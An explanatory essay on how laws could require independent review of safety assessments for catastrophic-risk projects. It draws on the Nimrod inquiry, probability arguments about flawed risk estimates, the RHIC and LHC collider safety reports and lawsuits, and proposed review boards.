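# Independent external review of catastrophic-risk safety assessments: how a law could require it, and what existing reviews show

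## What an external review tests, and why a safety assessment may need one

Some projects carry a small chance of enormous harm. Physicists build colliders that reach new energies, virologists alter dangerous pathogens, utilities run nuclear reactors near cities, and companies train AI systems whose abilities they cannot fully predict. Before such a project starts, the people responsible for it usually write a safety assessment explaining why they think the risk is acceptable. In an independent external review, someone outside the project tests that explanation. Some laws require such a review, but where no law does, it happens only if the people responsible for the project invite it.

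Suppose a laboratory wants to run a new kind of experiment, and its own scientists report that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. They know the subject better than almost anyone, but they also want the experiment to go ahead. Nobody outside the laboratory can demand their calculations, question them, or delay the experiment until they answer. A review law would give an outside reviewer that power. Its drafters would have to decide what the reviewer should look for and how much doubt should be enough to pause the experiment.

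### The basic terms

A *safety assessment* is the document or argument that a project's backers, or a government agency, use to conclude that the project's risk is acceptable. The *proponent* is the person, company, laboratory or agency that wants the project to go ahead. An *external reviewer* is an independent third party, such as a court, board, academy committee or auditor, assigned to test the safety assessment. In a house sale, the seller is the proponent, the report from the seller's engineer saying the building is sound is the safety assessment, and the buyer's surveyor is the external reviewer.

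That surveyor could do either of two jobs. In a *reliability review*, the reviewer checks whether the safety assessment can be trusted, without estimating the risk again. The surveyor would check whether the engineer went up into the roof and whether his conclusion follows from what he saw there. In a *compliance audit*, the reviewer checks whether the proponent did what a law, or the proponent's own published policy, requires. The surveyor would check whether the certificates are signed and in date, and could pass a house with rotten rafters.

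The *standard of doubt* is how strong the doubt about safety, or about the assessment, must be before someone pauses the project. For example, a criminal jury acquits if it has a reasonable doubt, while a civil judge asks which side's account is more likely. A *pause*, unlike a permanent ban, ends when stated conditions are met, as when inspectors close a restaurant kitchen until the owner has cleaned it. The *default rule* determines what happens if the reviewer says nothing or runs out of time. The project may go ahead, as a bank pays a standing order unless the customer cancels it, or it may have to wait, as a bank holds a cheque that needs two signatures until both people have signed. *Catastrophic risk* here means a risk of mass death or comparable damage, though each statute sets its own threshold, and *existential risk* means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's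 prospects.

### An aircraft that was safe on paper

The gap between the two kinds of review has led to deaths. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan, then caught fire when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All fourteen people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, a kind of safety assessment that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written it, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), called it "riddled with errors".

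In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, recalled that 40% of the risks in the safety case remained open or badly mitigated, including the one that proved fatal. He said auditors of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. He quoted a former railway inspector's evidence to the earlier Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry that auditors would "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case was adequate. A single accident can't show how common this problem is, but it does suggest that naming an independent adviser achieves little unless someone has told the adviser to challenge the safety case's argument.

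Buhl and colleagues reach a similar position for AI developers, several of which publish frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities. They think a developer must show both that it followed its framework and why doing so keeps the risk acceptable, and that readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Nimrod's safety case was careless, but careful ones need testing too. The best-known explanation of why is a short probability argument in *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008; final version in the *Journal of Risk Research*, 2010). The paper argues that nobody should take a figure of one in a billion at face value, even from competent and honest authors. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, but the public wants to know the chance whether or not it is sound.

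Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". Either the argument is sound or it is not, so the total probability of X splits into two parts that cannot overlap:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things both hold equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for "the probability of X given A", this turns the sum into

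P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report supplies P(X|A) and nothing else. In the paper's worked example P(X|A) is 10⁻⁹, one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader allows only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a critical flaw. Even with a flaw disaster would be unlikely, and the reader puts that at one in a thousand as well. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

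The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the scientists refined their work and lowered their own estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², the total would barely change. It would fall tenfold if a reviewer checked the argument thoroughly enough to reduce the chance of a flaw to one in ten thousand. A reliability review can therefore be very useful even if the reviewer never offers a rival estimate.

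An extra one-in-a-million chance of harm matters little for ordinary hazards. It would be negligible if the scientists had reported a risk of one in ten, and nobody would commission a review over it if the harm were a house fire. But if the harm were a billion deaths, the same extra chance would mean an expected loss of a thousand lives.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its *theory*, its *model* or its *calculation*. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory (Newton's mechanics, or Einstein's), a model that applies it to the case (the positions, speeds and masses, and a decision about which other planets to include), and a calculation that turns the model into a number. The theory and model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for an asteroid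 but not for an electron in an atom.

Able people have made errors in theories, models and calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat. His theory was flawed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay warms the Earth from within. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the part played by one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a basic calculation error, in which a contractor's software used imperial units and NASA's own software expected metric ones.

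With T, M and C for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, the chance that the argument is sound becomes

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The model term depends on the theory, since a model built on a bad theory is unlikely to be adequate. The calculation term is independent because a calculation can be correct even if its assumptions are wrong. With invented figures of 99.9% confidence in the theory, 99% in the model and 99.5% in the calculation, there is a 1.6% chance that something is wrong, mostly because of the model. The chance of error also grows with the number of steps. Ord and colleagues counted around thirty in one paper on collider safety, and even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a slip at each would give a 0.3% chance of error overall.

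Calculations, models and theories need different kinds of review. A programmer with access to the code can rerun a calculation. Judging a model takes someone who knows what its builders might have left out and who has no stake in the answer, since people who expect a result tend to build models that produce it. If the theory itself has a gap, as Kelvin's did, a reviewer can do little except say how well tested the theory is.

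### How often do careful arguments fail?

Nobody collects statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrowed rates from other fields, starting with how often journals retract (withdraw) published papers. An analysis of biomedical papers found that journals retracted about 6 in 100,000. Its authors estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones.

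Later counts have reached the lower end of that range. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that journals have retracted 0.12% of papers published in 2021, and that the rate has doubled about every 5.6 years. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports an average retraction rate of 0.11% for 2000 to 2024, with 0.03% in physics and 0.32% in electrical engineering and computer science.

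The agreement with "one in a thousand" is partly luck. Ord and colleagues set fraud aside and relied on a count in which 62% of retractions came from honest mistakes. A later count of 2,047 retracted articles by Fang and colleagues (quoted in *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*) attributed only 21% to error and 67% to misconduct, and Zhou and colleagues name systematic fraud as the main cause of the recent surge in retractions. If a fifth of the 2021 retractions reflect honest error, the rate of retraction for honest error is nearer one paper in 4,000. But journals retract a paper only when somebody notices a serious flaw, so serious flaws must be more common than retractions.

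Statistical slips are far more common. Ord and colleagues cite a 2004 finding that about 11% of the statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, showed that the 2004 paper had itself used an invalid test for its other main result. The 11% figure still held, though many of the errors behind it were trivial. Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)³*, then criticised Jeng's reasoning and admitted that they too had missed a problem that someone else spotted. They wrote that one reason peer reviewers miss such errors is that reviewers seldom see the data or computer code, and so cannot check the parts of an analysis that matter most. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, a much larger check covering 16,695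 articles, reports at least one inconsistent p-value (the figure researchers use to judge whether chance could explain a result) in half of them, and a gross inconsistency in 13%.

The last error rate taken from another field comes from hospitals, where staff give the wrong dose roughly 1 to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more accurate than hurried nurses and doctors, but not by many orders of magnitude, and estimate one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

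How far these error counts apply to safety reports is a matter of judgement. People who write safety reports usually have more time than a ward nurse and more colleagues reading drafts than the average academic. But they write about events that have never happened, so they have no series of outcomes to check their work against. "Not A" also requires an error that overturns the conclusion, and most of the errors in these counts would not. One in a thousand looks like a fair guess for a careful argument.

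Better evidence comes from an experiment described in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), in which seven expert teams from across Europe analysed the same ammonia storage plant using the same documents. Six of them calculated how often particular accidents would happen. For a road tanker breaking away from its unloading arm, the highest estimate was 14,000 times the lowest, so at least one team was wrong by a factor of more than 100, whatever the true frequency. The teams had assumed different lengths of pipe, considered different causes of failure, and taken different numbers from the same reference data. In an earlier exercise of this kind, the error ranges each team gave for its own results were much narrower than the spread between teams.

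Still, those six teams largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, and all seven found the most important hazards. So a reviewer has some reason to trust an assessment that ranks dangers, but much less to trust one whose conclusion depends on an absolute probability such as "one in a billion".

### Does doubt always raise the risk?

A flawed report might also have overstated the danger, but Ord and colleagues answer that when the reported figure is already close to zero, there is almost no room below it, so practically any other value will be higher.

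The online essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* qualifies that answer. A reader who finds a flaw in an argument moves back towards the prior, the probability they would have given before hearing it. If a forecaster's model gives a candidate a 99.9999999% chance of winning an election and the model turns out to be broken, the reader returns to roughly even odds. But Bob's one-in-a-billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players is already the prior and doesn't rest on a clever argument. Learning that the lottery is rigged gives no reason to think it is rigged for Bob.

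Everything then turns on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the report is wrong. Keeping the other figures from the worked example:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The formula changes nothing in the bottom row. Ord and colleagues concede, about colliders, that hardly anyone knows what value to use. Their case is strongest where somebody has described a credible route to disaster and the proponent wrote the safety assessment to rule it out. The low risk figure then rests on the assessment's argument, and an argument that deserves 99% confidence can cut the risk by a factor of a hundred at most, however low the reported figure. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, as Ord and colleagues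 remark, but not dropping it might too, and the formula gives a reviewer little to work with when nobody has proposed a mechanism.

They also apply the argument to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is mistaken and readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimated risk is still 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the reported risk.

The other objection they consider is that some doubt always remains, which seems to make every project impermissible. They reply that the doubt only has to shrink until P(X|not A) × P(not A) is small compared with the stakes. This reply is logically sound, but it leaves open how small is small enough, which depends partly on what would be lost by pausing. A legislature has to decide this when it writes a standard of doubt.

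### Why a second argument helps only if it is independent

The main way to reduce the doubt is to add another argument for safety. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the worked example, this lowers the overall risk from one in a million to about two in a billion.

If half of each argument's chance of failure comes from a premise that both share, such as a single set of measurements, that premise will be false five times in ten thousand, and both arguments will then fail however good the rest may be. The overall risk is about one in two million, so the second argument has only halved it. If the two arguments share every weak point, the second does not reduce the risk.

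Agreement between experts can mislead in the same way. Two of the ammonia teams gave the same frequency, 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, for a ship breaking away from its unloading arm. Both had used the same failure rate per shipment, so a reviewer who saw only the final numbers would have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, finding separate theories and models that lead to the same answer, and setting up a "red team" to argue that the project is dangerous.

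### Six questions for any review

A law has to turn these points into rules on appointments, powers and deadlines. Six questions identify the choices, and they apply equally to reactors, drug trials and AI companies.

1. Who appoints and pays the reviewer? A proponent who does both can choose someone lenient.
2. What is the reviewer asked? The task may be a reliability review, a compliance audit or a fresh estimate of the risk.
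3. What may the reviewer see? Without the data and code, nobody can rerun a calculation.
4. When does the reviewer report? Advice that arrives after the experiment has begun may come too late to prevent anything.
5. What standard of doubt applies? If any doubt at all were enough, no project would ever start, and if the reviewer had to prove danger, very few would ever stop.
6. What follows from an adverse finding? It may bring a pause, a duty to reply in public, or nothing, and the default rule decides what happens if no finding comes.

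## Particle colliders: safety reports that no court examined

A particle collider accelerates beams of protons or atomic nuclei to almost the speed of light and crashes them into each other, so that physicists can study what comes out. Two of these machines have made people fear for the planet. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began its experiments in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, started up in 2008. Each laboratory asked physicists to write a safety assessment. Opponents asked courts in several countries to stop the LHC, but none of those courts examined whether the assessments were reliable.

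### Three feared mechanisms

At RHIC the main fear was of *strangelets*, hypothetical tiny lumps of matter containing strange quarks. Protons and neutrons consist of two other kinds of quark, up and down, but theorists have speculated that matter that also contains strange quarks might be more stable. A negatively charged strangelet would attract positively charged atomic nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until the Earth had shrunk to a dense ball about a hundred metres across.

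The main fear about the LHC was that it might make *microscopic black holes*. A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing can escape. A collider might make a tiny one by squeezing enough energy into a small enough space. The black hole could then settle inside the Earth and swallow it, perhaps very slowly.

*Vacuum decay* would be worse than either. Physicists think empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. A violent enough collision might shift a small region into a lower state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

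### Brookhaven's review

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who worried that RHIC might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but added that strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He called a strangelet disaster implausible, but the press took up the story. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law professor's history of the dispute, Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

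The four worked outside the laboratory, at MIT, Yale and the Institute for Advanced Study, but its director had picked them, and one of them, Wit Busza, was the spokesman of PHOBOS, one of RHIC's four original experiments. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), finished that September, they saw no reason to delay the machine. They pointed out that a strangelet could be dangerous only if strange matter was stable in bulk, very small lumps of it lasted long enough to matter, a collision could make one, and its charge was negative. They thought each of these four conditions unlikely.

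They also used the *cosmic-ray argument*. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that have struck the Moon, the stars and each other for billions of years, often with more energy than a collider can supply. If such collisions were dangerous, they should have caused a disaster already. The argument looks very strong for vacuum decay. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. They divided the second number by the first and got a probability below 2 × 10⁻³⁶ that RHIC would cause vacuum decay.

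The cosmic-ray argument is weaker for strangelets. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it came to rest, while one made in a collider could be almost still. Jaffe and colleagues admitted that the cosmic-ray bounds would fail under sufficiently odd assumptions, and said that their case rested mainly on theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several more ways the bounds could fail, but accepted that these did not affect the theoretical case.

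Jaffe and colleagues judged the danger to be "beyond any reasonable level of concern", but did not try to say what probability of disaster would be acceptable. In effect, they both assessed the risk and decided how much doubt was acceptable.

Three theorists at CERN wrote a second paper on RHIC, which concluded that the machine could run safely for 500 million years. They had competing interests. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC might have benefited CERN, but CERN was also planning heavy-ion collisions, which the same fears could have threatened. Johnson reports that both this paper and Brookhaven's contained serious mathematical errors that understated the risk. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, pointed out the errors on his own initiative. By the time he wrote *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the RHIC experiments were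 under way.

### Evidence from survivors

When RHIC had been running for about five years, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) pointed out a more basic flaw. Because of an *observation selection effect*, nobody can infer safety from the Earth's survival alone. If vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any remaining observers would still look back on a long, undisturbed past, because nobody would be left in the sterilised regions.

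Their remedy was to use objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets in the solar system are still there, and so are many stars more than ten billion years old, which counts against black holes and strangelets. It says nothing about vacuum decay, because a bubble travelling at the speed of light would give no sign of itself before it arrived. For that case they used the Earth's age. If regions of space were often destroyed, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, yet the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place at most once in a billion years. Taking from the Brookhaven report that nature triggers these events at least a thousand times as often as a collider would, they arrived at a corrected bound:

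10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹² a year

Kent disputed this too, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If a planet faces the same danger every year, he argued, its chance of surviving long enough to produce observers doesn't depend on when it formed, so we can't infer the danger from the Earth's late formation. The inference works only if the catastrophe could also have struck before the planet existed. His objection is weaker for vacuum decay, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom needed the argument, because vacuum decay would ruin a region whether or not planets had formed there yet.

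Kent's objection to the last step of the Brookhaven analysis is harder to answer. He wrote that, on the most cautious assumptions, the analysis shows only that the collider risk is less than a tenth of the natural risk, which would make the bound 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He also denied that a risk of 10⁻¹² a year was reassuring. For the six billion people then alive, it meant an expected loss of 0.006 lives a year, or one death in about 170 years, so this second objection depends mostly on counting the future generations who would never be born.

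The mistake about survivors was logical, and Bostrom worked in a philosophy faculty. A panel of only physicists may not be the best one to find such an error.

### How the black-hole argument changed

Brookhaven's reviewers had quickly dismissed black holes because they estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10²² times too weak to matter. They called a dangerous accelerator "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Their calculation assumed that space has three dimensions. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that if space has extra dimensions, gravity could be far stronger at very short distances. In that case, the LHC, then under construction, might make a black hole every second.

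CERN's management asked for a new study. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) accepted that the LHC might make black holes but argued that they would evaporate at once through *Hawking radiation*, which Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 and nobody has observed. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the theory, co-wrote a paper that called it an open question whether real black holes radiate. Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for them not to.

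CERN then needed an argument that would hold even if black holes were stable. Two physicists supplied it in 2008, and a new CERN report relied on their work.

| Report | Authors | Why black holes pose no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, 1999 | Four university and institute physicists, one of them the spokesman of a RHIC experiment | RHIC is far too weak to make them |
| CERN, 2003 | Six physicists, one of them at CERN | They would evaporate at once |
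| CERN, 2008 | Five physicists, four of them at CERN | They would evaporate, and even stable ones would grow too slowly or would already have destroyed dense stars |

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, sees a pattern in which physicists gave a confident assurance, abandoned it when new theory undermined it, and then gave another with equal confidence. This is a little unfair to the last step, because *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) still offers evaporation as its first argument and adds the others in case it fails. Scientists should revise an argument when one of its premises comes into doubt. But the reviewers of 1999 were wrong about what the next machine might do, and a court that had relied on their word would have had no warning of the error, which someone noticed after only two years.

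### The final argument

The Earth's survival was not enough to rule out danger from black holes, just as it was not enough for strangelets. Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth, "and the planet still exists". Besides the selection effect, this argument has a physical gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light. The Earth or the Sun would stop it if it had an electric charge, and both have survived, but a neutral one could pass straight through. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel, so a black hole might be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

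Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed the gap with two arguments. Both depend on the distance at which gravity would change from its stronger, higher-dimensional form to the familiar one. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an atom is an ångström or two across), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to do any harm before the Sun died. If the distance is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, and destroyed them. But astronomers can see such stars that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at every distance.

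The physicists' case is strong. The LHC would be dangerous only if space had extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes did not evaporate, they still lost their electric charge by a process much like evaporation, and the reasoning about stars was also wrong. The evidence from stars avoids the selection effect, because people would still be here to notice if white dwarfs were missing. It also comes from telescopes and doesn't depend on Hawking's theory, so it is a largely independent second argument.

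One challenge received only a partial answer. In August 2008 Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist writing in his own time, argued that a different model of black holes might escape the limits. He also argued that Giddings and Mangano had assumed a minimum size for black holes, and that smaller ones might pass through white dwarfs. He proposed that CERN raise the collider's energy in small steps. Johnson recounts that Giddings and Mangano replied to the first point within three weeks but did not answer the second. The physicists whose model Plaga had used later published a paper arguing that the LHC was safe. The point about size may well have had a good answer, but nobody had the power to require Giddings and Mangano to give one.

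### Who checked CERN's reports

Six people wrote the 2003 study, and five of them worked at institutions in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany. The group that wrote the 2008 report was closer to CERN, whose management commissioned it. Four of its five members worked there. The report lists the fifth, Igor Tkachev, at a Russian institute, though Johnson found that the original version had listed him at CERN too. One of those four, Michelangelo Mangano, also co-wrote the black-hole paper on which the group relied, with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara. In 2006 CERN had approved Giddings for a visiting post, which he took up after the paper appeared.

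The President of the CERN Council, on which the member governments sit, then asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* records that a panel of five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined both papers. According to the CERN Courier, the panel endorsed them, and all twenty members of the committee agreed before the Council met. CERN (2008) describes the committee's members as independent external scientists and adds that peer-reviewed journals had accepted the papers.

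This review was a real check by very able people before the LHC started. But the panel belonged to CERN's own advisory body, and its members came from a field whose researchers had waited years for the LHC. No law set how much doubt about safety was acceptable, or required CERN to wait if the panel objected.

The wording also grew stronger at each stage. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance". Ellis and colleagues wrote of "no conceivable danger", the committee excluded "any possibility" of danger, and CERN's Director General called the risk "pure fiction". In 2010 John Ellis, the 2008 report's lead author, told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and that their result was a "foregone conclusion", although he accepted that the public had a right to see the arguments. He may have been right about the physics, but a reviewer who considers the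 result a foregone conclusion is a poor choice to test it.

### What safe running shows

RHIC and the LHC have both run without causing any of these disasters. In 2015 the LHC reached 13 trillion electronvolts, close to its design energy of 14 trillion. Some predictions have since proved wrong. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist and the best-known critic in Germany, had calculated that the world might end little more than five years after full-energy collisions began. More than ten years have passed since the LHC came close to full energy.

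Safe running is much weaker evidence about slow disasters. Shortly before the start, Ellis told colleagues that the working machine would soon prove the safety report right. Johnson objects that a black hole could grow unnoticed for a very long time. Giddings and Mangano calculated that, in one scenario with a single extra dimension, a black hole would take at least 300,000 years to destroy the Earth. Evidence from white dwarfs, rather than safe running, rules this scenario out. A decade without disaster is also little evidence of the safety reports' quality, because a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would almost certainly have run safely too.

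The LHC had ordinary accidents. In 2007 a magnet unit burst during a test because its designers had got a simple balance of forces wrong. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, was "dumbfounded" that four engineering reviews had missed the mistake. This shows that four reviews can share a blind spot, though a magnet fault has no bearing on black holes.

### The lawsuits

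In 2008 Wagner, who wrote the 1999 letter, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued CERN, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab in federal court in Hawaii. They had no lawyer. In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, they relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any "major federal action" that significantly affects the environment. The United States had paid for part of the LHC, and Fermilab supplied magnets.

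Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September 2008. According to Conflict of Laws' *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (2008), she found that American involvement in the LHC was not a major federal action, so the Act did not apply, and that the plaintiffs had offered no other basis for a federal court to hear them. She did not decide whether they had *standing*, the right to bring a claim, which in US federal courts requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. She wrote that "this extremely complex debate is of concern to more than just the physicists." A victory for the plaintiffs would have brought only a pause while the agencies prepared their statement.

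The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Hawaii, rejected the appeal in 2010 for lack of standing. The court held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. It also held that, because the United States did not control CERN, the feared destruction of the Earth could not be attributed to the US government's failure to prepare an environmental impact statement.

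European courts did not review the collider's safety either. A Swiss court dismissed a claim against CERN because treaties give the laboratory immunity in Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in a short email that gave no reasons. The claimant in the Swiss case also sued the German government, asking it to use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation, and lost. In February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up a complaint about that defeat because the complainant had not explained coherently how the collider would cause the harm. The court held that general distrust of physics was not enough, and that the complainant had to show at least a conceivable link between the collider and the feared disaster, however large the disaster.

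Only the German ruling came close to setting a standard of doubt, and it put the burden of meeting it on the project's opponent. This is reasonable, because otherwise anyone could halt any project by naming a large enough catastrophe. But it also means that a citizen must master the physics before a court will question the laboratory.

### The barriers to review

*Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the dispute, describes the obstacles an outside reviewer would have faced. The most immediate was jurisdiction, because CERN's host countries had promised it immunity and other countries had no control over it. The next was standing, because the law of injury deals badly with a harm that has not happened, may never happen, and would affect everyone alike.

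A court that got past both would have needed experts, because very few people can follow the science, and a judge can't check a calculation about black holes in six dimensions. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* quotes Johnson's view that these experts "are either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives". CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research. Most of the rest are their colleagues and friends. They also remember 1993, when the US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion, and many physicists lost their jobs. Mangano once told an audience that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". Francesco Calogero, a physicist who had examined the RHIC reports, complained in 2000 that many colleagues cared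 more about how their words would affect public relations than about complete objectivity. Witnesses for the other side also have a stake if they believe that they are about to die.

No one could verify the probability either. There are no earlier disasters of this kind to compare it with, and Johnson points out that a proper estimate may require the physics that the experiment is meant to discover. Ord and colleagues showed that when the reported probability is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the report is larger. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't settle the question for a court, because the result depends on how the loss of the Earth is valued. If the loss counts as infinite, even the smallest risk rules out the experiment. But American injury law gives a dead person's estate nothing for the death itself, so by that measure a sudden end of the world would count as no loss.

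## Proposed laws drawn from the collider dispute: review boards, courts and a reliability test

No court tested the colliders' safety assessments, but the dispute led several lawyers to propose laws for testing such assessments. Arvidsson compares these proposals in his thesis and adds his own. The proposals differ mainly on whether the reviewer has to settle the scientific question.

### Reviewers who judge the risk

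Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, suggested in his book *Catastrophe* (2004) that Congress create a board to review every research project in certain fields, including high-energy physics. The board would forbid any project it found would create "an undue risk to human survival". Posner called such measures "highly tentative". His calculation about RHIC shows how much the board might have to guess.

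He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting it to present value, and put the chance of disaster at one in ten million a year for ten years. He then took the value of RHIC's research and subtracted the machine's cost and the expected loss:

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (10⁻⁷ × 10 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

On these figures RHIC was not worth running. But Posner said he had plucked his figure for the value of the research, $250 million a year, "out of the air". Johnson tried $350 million a year, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the loss to allow for future generations, but the gain is still about $950 million with the doubling restored. A board that defined "undue" in this way could justify almost any answer.

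In his 2004 critique of the RHIC assessments, Kent argued that physicists and the public should agree on a risk limit before anyone planned a risky experiment. The CERN theorists who said that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years had in effect accepted a risk of up to 2 × 10⁻⁸ over its ten-year life, or up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent calculated that a limit consistent with the rules on radiation would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if regulators placed no value on future generations. With a fixed limit, the board wouldn't have to put a value on research, but it would still have to decide whether to believe the laboratory's figure. An argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed can't support a figure like 10⁻¹⁵ on its own.

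The legal scholar Peterson proposed a science court that would decide which side was right, and wrote that courts "must, to the extent possible, become the experts." This could work in a field with plenty of impartial scientists to teach the judges, but in the collider dispute nearly everyone who could have taught them had a stake in the experiment.

Wilson, another legal scholar, proposed a treaty on dangerous new technologies, starting with nanotechnology, bioengineering and AI. A body of experts would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level. If so, governments might have to regulate the technology or prohibit it until researchers knew more, and its developers might have to refute the concern before they could continue.

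Manfred Kohler's model law, which the Regulatory Institute published in 2018, would set up an authority that could suspend a project while it investigated the risks. The authority would also keep a register of projects, accept anonymous warnings, and employ only people with no stake in the work they investigated. The law would allow a project that carried an existential risk only if it reduced another existential risk that was more likely. To apply that rule, the authority would need to compare the probabilities of the two risks, but in the collider dispute nobody could verify the probability of a single risk.

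### Reviewers who judge the assessment

Johnson thinks that judges, who can't check the equations, can instead examine the people who wrote them and the conditions in which those people worked, much as accident investigators do. He would have judges look for four kinds of weakness in a safety assessment: unsettled theory, faulty work, credulity or neglect, and bias or influence. Any one of these could justify an order to stop. In 2021 he added a fifth, fraud.

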